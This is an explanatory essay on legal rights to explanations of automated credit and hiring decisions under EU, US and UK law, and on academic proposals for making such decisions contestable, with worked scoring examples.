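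The court ruled that computing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (quoted in Górski, 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*). Otherwise, nobody would have owed the applicant a proper explanation, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it. In practice, however, an applicant can rarely see how heavily a lender relied on a score.

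### A phone contract for €10 a month

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). The customer, known in the case as CK, asked D&B how it had assessed her. A court ruled that D&B owed her more information than it had given, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling thought D&B had already done enough. CK went to court again, and the Vienna court noted that the information D&B had given her suggested good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

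The Vienna court referred the legal questions to the Court of Justice, which answered them in February 2025. A company in D&B's position must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result, in a form the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow either. The Court of Justice suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result.

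The 2025 ruling goes further than some national courts had. According to Górski, courts in Amsterdam and Austria had required companies to disclose only the general weights that a system uses for everyone. An adviser to the Court of Justice in the SCHUFA case had wanted people to get the reasons for their own result as well. The ruling supports the adviser's view, since it concerns what the company did with one person's data.

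The bank in the earlier example scores applicants on income, debt and years at their address, and approves those who score above 0.50. It could tell the applicant who scored 0.40, "With a debt of $6,000 instead of $12,000, you would have been approved." The court had this kind of statement in mind. The bank's formula is also short enough for the applicant to check the arithmetic herself. The court objected to complex formulas, and its objection is plainly right for a model with a million weights.

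D&B had also relied on trade secrecy. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would endanger a company's secrets, but the Court of Justice rejected such a general rule. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Eric Loomis had no such procedure in Wisconsin, and neither he nor the judges who considered his risk score saw the secret formula.

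In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 for failing to tell a customer why its software had rejected his credit card application. He had a good SCHUFA credit score and a high regular income, so he asked for the reason. The bank described its scoring procedure in general terms but refused to say why it considered him a poor risk. The authority concluded that he could not meaningfully challenge the decision without knowing which facts had counted against him.

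### Two newer European rights

Since 20 November 2026, the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has given consumers a more explicit right to ask for human intervention when a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their own view and a review of the decision. Górski points out that automated processing only has to be "involved", a much lower threshold than the GDPR's. A bank can't avoid this duty by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The directive does not cover mortgages, and it takes effect through national laws, so the details differ between countries.

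The law's wording is still vague. The lender must explain the "logic" of the processing and its "significance and effects", which could mean anything from a sentence saying that AI was used to a list of weights. Further court cases will probably have to settle how much detail a borrower can expect.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers more kinds of decision. It applies when an organisation uses an AI system that the Act lists as high-risk, such as one that ranks job applicants, to make a decision that seriously affects someone. If the person considers that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation that used the system owes the explanation, even if an employee made the final choice. The job candidate rejected by a personnel officer who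 used ranking software could therefore ask the employer for an explanation.

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides a right to an explanation. Górski concludes that it therefore leaves credit scoring to the Consumer Credit Directive. Article 86 also does not entitle a passenger to an explanation of why an automated car braked, because driving software is not on the list of systems it covers.

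The date Article 86 takes effect is hard to determine. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most duties for the listed high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, but the postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a later chapter and the amendment did not change it, so on paper it has applied since August 2026.

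A company could still argue that nobody can use the right yet, because Article 86 concerns high-risk systems and the provision that classifies the listed systems as high-risk has been postponed. A rejected candidate could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list, and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to. Both readings are plausible, and only a court can settle which is right.

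Even if the candidate won that argument, the employer might have little to tell her. Sovrano and colleagues explain that the Act requires suppliers to give their customers instructions, including guidance on interpreting a system's outputs. That duty starts in December 2027. Until then, an employer could owe a candidate an explanation even though the Act does not yet require its supplier to help write it.

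The amended Act covers high-risk systems that were already in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore go on using the same ranking program for years without having to give anyone an explanation under Article 86.

The available explanation methods may not give candidates what the Act requires either. In Sovrano and colleagues' ratings, none of the ten methods scored more than 4 out of 5 for completeness. DiCE, a popular program for generating counterfactuals, scored 1 for stability, so it could give two nearly identical candidates quite different explanations. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, though the researchers then revised every score. Even a high score would not prove that an explanation is lawful.

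### American reasons and British proposals

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender must tell a refused applicant the specific main reasons, or tell them that they can ask for these. Saying that the applicant did not reach the required score does not meet this requirement. The duty applies whether a person or a machine made the decision.

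The official commentary on the regulations describes two acceptable ways of picking the main reasons from a scoring system. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. In the bank's formula, the average applicant has an income of $35,000, a debt of $8,000 and four years at an address. Suppose that people who just pass have averages of $39,000, $11,000 and one year, which give a score of 0.51. The refused applicant has $30,000, $12,000 and one year, so her shortfalls are:

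| Factor | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Debt | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Years at address | 0.12 | 0 |

The main reason is her short time at the address under the first method and her income under the other. Both notices would be lawful, and both could be very brief, because the commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her. In the commentary's example, a notice may state "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

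A separate American law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, is more useful to someone who suspects a mistake. If a lender refuses credit because of a credit report, it must name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute anything false, and the agency must normally investigate within 30 days.

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
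| GDPR | Fully automated decisions with serious effects | How the company used their data to reach the result, and usually human intervention |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Consumer credit assessments that involve automated processing | A clear explanation and a review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions made with listed high-risk systems, unless another EU law gives the right | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
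| US credit rules | Refusals of credit by people or machines | The main reasons, and the credit report if the lender used one |

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. A 2025 Act allows companies to make fully automated decisions in more situations, but people can still get information about such a decision, make their case, ask for human intervention and contest the outcome.

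The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, thinks that British law as a whole does not do enough. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026, describes the rules as patchy and confused, with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. It concludes that some people harmed by AI will get no redress, partly because they often do not know that AI affected them. A right to an explanation does not help people who don't know there is anything to explain.

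The Joint Committee on Human Rights also objects that developers can pass legal liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less powerful and worse placed to spot the risks. It wants a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. These recommendations to the government do not change anyone's rights by themselves.

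### Changing the next decision or challenging the last one

In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice linked the right to an explanation to the right to contest a decision. It is not obvious that the explanation it suggested is much help with that. "With a debt of $6,000, you would have been approved" can be useful to the loan applicant in two different situations:

- She really owes $12,000. She can pay off half of it and apply again. This is recourse, meaning what a person can do to get a different decision in future.
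- She owes only $6,000, and the bank has the wrong figure. She can demand that it correct the record and reverse the refusal. This is contestability, a person's ability to show that a past decision was wrong and have it revoked.

Huang and Grote describe recourse as cooperative. The applicant accepts the decision, and the bank gains a better customer if she follows its advice. Contesting a decision is adversarial, because she believes the bank made a mistake and the bank may prefer not to find out whether it did. The bank can also choose which explanation to give her. If it suspects an error in its record of her debt, it could truthfully tell her that earning $11,000 more would change the decision, and she would not think to check the debt figure.

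The two aims also require different facts. A program designed to give practical advice will focus on things people can change, such as their savings. It will leave out most of the facts that show unlawful treatment, such as race or age, because people can't change them.

How much a person has to prove also matters. Huang and Grote distinguish between having enough information to start a review and having enough to overturn the decision. They count a decision as contestable if the person has enough to start a review. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König look for stronger evidence, enough that a bank should reverse its decision by its own standards.

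### What it means for a refusal to be wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues start from the bank's aim of lending to people who will repay. For each applicant they define three decisions, where 1 means approval and 0 means refusal:

d* = y

d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Here y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. The list x contains the true facts about her that the bank considers, and p(x) is the true probability that someone with those facts repays. The bank has only its own record of those facts, x̃, and its model's estimate of that probability, p̂. The threshold τ is the lowest probability of repayment the bank will accept.

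The first line gives the decision that is right about her, the second gives the decision that is right on the evidence, and the last gives the bank's actual decision. A refusal is "normatively contestable" if it differs from the first and "epistemically contestable" if it differs from the second.

A decision can be right on the evidence and still wrong about most of the people it affects. Suppose that 80 out of every 100 people with the same income, debt and address history as a loan applicant repay, and the bank lends only when the probability of repayment is above 90 per cent. Refusing all 100 is right on the evidence, but wrong about 80 of them. None of the 80 could complain that the bank had misread the facts it considered.

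Holding the bank to its own standards is useful in practice because most disputes never reach a court, and the bank can hardly reject its own policy in a negotiation. But the definitions do not help someone challenge the policy itself, for example if she thinks that a threshold of 90 per cent is unreasonable or that the bank should not consider her address at all.

### An error next door

People often judge an explanation by common sense, and suspect that something is wrong if a tiny change would have reversed the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this intuition is right, but that less follows from it than one might hope.

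The theorem concerns two very similar applicants who ought to get the same decision. If the model approves one and refuses the other, at least one of those decisions is a mistake. Either the refusal was wrong, or it was right and the other applicant should have been refused too. The applicant who receives the explanation cannot tell which is true.

They give an example with a single input between 0 and 1. The true probability of repaying equals the input, so someone with an input of 0.2 has a 20 per cent chance of repaying. The threshold is 0.5. The model's estimates are badly wrong. They are twice the input for inputs below 0.5, and 2 minus twice the input for inputs of 0.5 or more.

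| Input | True probability | Right decision on the evidence | Model's estimate | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | Refuse | 0.40 | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | Refuse | 0.52 | Approve |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | Approve | 0.80 | Approve |

(The paper compares 0.20 with 0.25, but at 0.25 the estimate is exactly 0.5, which does not exceed the threshold. An input of 0.26 avoids the problem.)

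The applicant at 0.20 learns that she would have got the loan at 0.26. The difference is tiny, so she reasonably suspects an error. The bank was right to refuse her, but the model's approval at 0.26 is an error. If the bank fixed the model, it would still refuse her and would also refuse an applicant at 0.26.

The last row shows that an explanation can reveal even less. Around 0.60, the model's estimate falls as the input rises, although the true probability increases. LIME would reveal this error, but every decision for inputs between 0.5 and 0.7 is still right because the estimates, though wrong, stay above the threshold.

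Freiesleben and colleagues found the same structure in real credit records, where a model refused an applicant but would have accepted the same person for a loan just 38 marks larger. The mistake could be the approval of the larger loan rather than the refusal. The model was also less accurate than approving everyone, which would have been right for about 70 per cent of the test cases, compared with the model's 68 per cent.

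Common sense can also be wrong about how similar people should be treated. Two loan applicants, aged 17 and 18, may be alike in every other way, but the law allows only the older one to sign a loan contract.

Whether this undermines explanations depends on how much proof one asks for. An oddity like the extra 38 marks is not enough to justify granting a loan, but it is a good reason for an employee to review the file, which is all Huang and Grote require. For most people, however, most models make a mistake on some similar case, so if every such mistake led to a review, the bank would review nearly every refusal.

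### When the explanation itself shows the wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside ethical objections such as discrimination, so their theorem covers only mistakes about who will repay. If someone complains that a model used race, an explanation can be direct evidence. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" identifies a wrong done to that person, whether or not a similar applicant was also treated wrongly.

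Huang and Grote therefore think that a candidate should be able to rely on any statement of a change that would have altered the result, even if a smaller change would also have altered it. They imagine a candidate called Kenji, who would have been hired with one more year of experience and would also have been hired if he were white. A program that searches for the smallest change might report only the missing year of experience.

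To check a decision thoroughly, an investigator has to test changes to combinations of protected features as well as to single ones. For example, a woman who is not white might still be rejected if she were white or if she were a man, but be accepted if she were a white man. With three protected features there are 7 changes to test, including the single ones, and with ten there are 1,023.

People often need more than an explanation to challenge a decision. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder who was turned down for low-skilled jobs after personality tests. He needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his illness had lowered his result and that the illness did not affect his work. Reports from earlier employers helped him show that his work was unaffected, but another candidate with the same result might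 not have had such reports.

And a model can pass every test of this kind and still discriminate, as the bank that scores people by neighbourhood does.

### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

If ordinary explanations rarely show that a refusal was wrong on the evidence, applicants need another way to challenge it. Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that can be enough: disagreement between equally good models, incorrect data, and facts the model did not consider.

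#### Equally good models that disagree

Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from. Suppose the bank trains 100 models on the same records by the same procedure, changing only choices like these, and they all do about equally well on test cases. Thirty would approve the applicant and 70 would refuse her. If approval is right on the evidence, 70 of the models are wrong about her. If refusal is right, 30 are wrong. So a bank that picked one of the models at random had at least a 30 per cent chance of getting her case wrong. In general,

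chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share of models that approve, share that refuse)

This assumes that the bank's data about her is correct and that it had no good reason to prefer the model it picked.

The result describes the bank's choice of model, not the refusal itself. If refusing her was right, the bank's model was right and the 30 models that would have approved her were wrong. A split of 70 to 30 against her shows that luck played a part in the decision, which is a good reason for a review but does not show that she should get the loan. Her case would be much stronger if 70 models approved her and the bank happened to be using one of the 30 that refused her.

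The test is also easy to get wrong. If the models split evenly over an applicant and the bank trains only two of them, the two will agree half the time, and when they do, the bank will report no disagreement. Freiesleben and colleagues want the bank to draw the models at random and without regard to the applicant's data, since it could otherwise choose models that support its decision. Training many models costs money, and no court has yet ruled that the GDPR requires it.

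#### Wrong data

It is simpler to show that the bank had the wrong facts. If the bank recorded the applicant's debt as $12,000 and she can prove that she owes $6,000, correcting the record raises her score from 0.40 to 0.52, which is enough for approval under the bank's own formula. This challenge depends on the formula being right, but the bank can hardly dispute a formula it uses to make its decisions.

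She needs to see her record to do this. A counterfactual is an inefficient way to reveal such an error, so Huang and Grote would have the bank show her the record and ask whether it is correct. The GDPR's right to see one's own data is older and gets less attention than its right to an explanation, but it is more useful for this kind of mistake.

She also needs to know whether the correction would affect the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues would therefore show people the data the bank used and let them run the model on corrected data.

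#### Facts the model did not consider

A person may be able to show that a decision was wrong even though the data was correct and the model used it properly. If software flags a student's essay as cheating, she can produce her handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The software processed only the final text, and a teacher who sees the drafts should reach a different conclusion.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that the best possible decisions are never wrong more often, on average, when they take more facts into account. As stated, the theorem holds only for a threshold of one half. Suppose that a bank approves applicants only if more than 92 per cent of similar applicants would repay, and that 95 out of a group of 100 would. The bank approves all 100 and makes five mistakes. A new fact then divides the group into 50 who would all repay and 50 of whom 45 would. The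 second group's repayment rate is 90 per cent, so the bank refuses all 50 and makes 45 mistakes.

The bank may still be better off if we count the cost of its mistakes instead of their number, because its high threshold implies that it considers a bad loan much worse than a lost customer. But the 45 people who would have repaid are still refused loans.

Applicants also choose which facts to submit, so the bank will hear about a new job but not about one the applicant is about to lose. The bank has no model for facts it never collected, so an employee has to judge how much they matter. These difficulties don't justify refusing to look at the facts. Both the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive give people a right to express their view, though neither obliges the lender to change its decision.

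Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people a claim to all three kinds of evidence. Their argument is most convincing for wrong data, since the GDPR expressly lets people see and correct the data a company holds about them. It is least convincing for disagreement between models, where they derive the claim from a general duty to minimise errors. The Court of Justice's suggestion about changed data in the Austrian case supports some version of "what if" answers, but the court did not rule that people may ask their own questions.

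### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote propose letting the applicant choose which changes to test, and test several, instead of receiving a single explanation picked by the bank. The bank then can't select the most flattering answer, and the applicant can use facts about her life that the bank doesn't know are relevant.

They illustrate this with an imaginary patient called Yaojun. A hospital's model predicts that he is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that it would not have done so if he were not vegan. The pattern is sensible, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron and too little iron causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that often leaves people with too much iron. He needs both the explanation, to learn which pattern the model relied on, and his diagnosis, to see why that pattern does not fit him.

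Yaojun had to know a lot about iron to make that argument. Most people would not know which questions to ask, and they would have only a few. Huang and Grote therefore want case workers to help, as Vredenburgh suggested. A case worker who knew the model and had seen earlier complaints could have told Behm to ask about the personality test. Huang and Grote also suggest publishing a summary of the features that matter most to the model on average, so that people know where to start.

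The bank has to limit the number of questions because the answers reveal its model. If it gave exact scores, the applicant could work out the whole formula from her own score and the answers to three more questions, changing one input at a time. Answering only "approved" or "refused" would reveal much less per question. A larger model would take far more questions to work out, but rivals could pool the answers given to thousands of customers. Some answers could also expose information about the people whose records the bank used to train its model.

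People who can pay for advice may also learn to present themselves more favourably without becoming better borrowers, which would disadvantage everyone else. Huang and Grote accept that such harms may sometimes outweigh the benefits. Their proposal is most attractive for important decisions with few cases, such as those on disability benefits, but it would be hard to provide a case worker for every refused phone contract.

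### Justification in place of explanation

Górski doubts that people need to know how the model works at all. Górski wants lenders to explain their decisions the way courts do in written reasons, by setting out the facts, the law and an argument that leads from them to the decision, and calls this "justifiable AI".

A Polish court may ask an expert for an opinion but is not bound by it, and it cannot justify its judgment merely by stating that the expert said so. Similarly, a bank that buys a score from a credit agency should have to explain why the score is a good reason to refuse this particular applicant. European data protection guidelines ask companies for a similar explanation, covering which kinds of data they used, why these are relevant and how they used the resulting profile in the decision.

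Górski argues that technical explanations let companies formally comply with the law without helping anyone. When researchers showed lawyers the lists of weights produced by tools such as LIME and SHAP, the lawyers were unsure how to interpret them. An ordinary borrower is unlikely to do better. Surveys suggest that banks use these tools mainly to improve their models.

This is a good argument against sending people weights, and it is consistent with the Court of Justice's ruling against complex formulas. A justification also gives the borrower the reason for a rule, which a counterfactual leaves out. If she is told only "With four years at your address, you would have been approved," she does not learn why moving house should count against anyone. A bank that had to justify the rule would need evidence that frequent movers repay less, and she could dispute that evidence.

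A justification can mislead because it need not give the actual reason for a decision. For example, a bank that scores people by neighbourhood could refuse an applicant, then find a large debt in their file and cite it in the refusal letter. The debt would be real and a sound ground for refusal, but it would have played no part in the decision. Written court judgments have the same weakness, but a higher court can overturn a judgment whose reasons do not support it.

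Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications from the case file and the output of explanation tools, with fixed rules to keep them accurate. This would make the letters cheap to produce, but it would also automate letters like the one that gives the debt as a respectable reason for refusal. An applicant or a regulator could catch such a letter by having the bank's scoring model run again with the debt removed. If the model still rejects the application, the debt cannot have been the whole reason.
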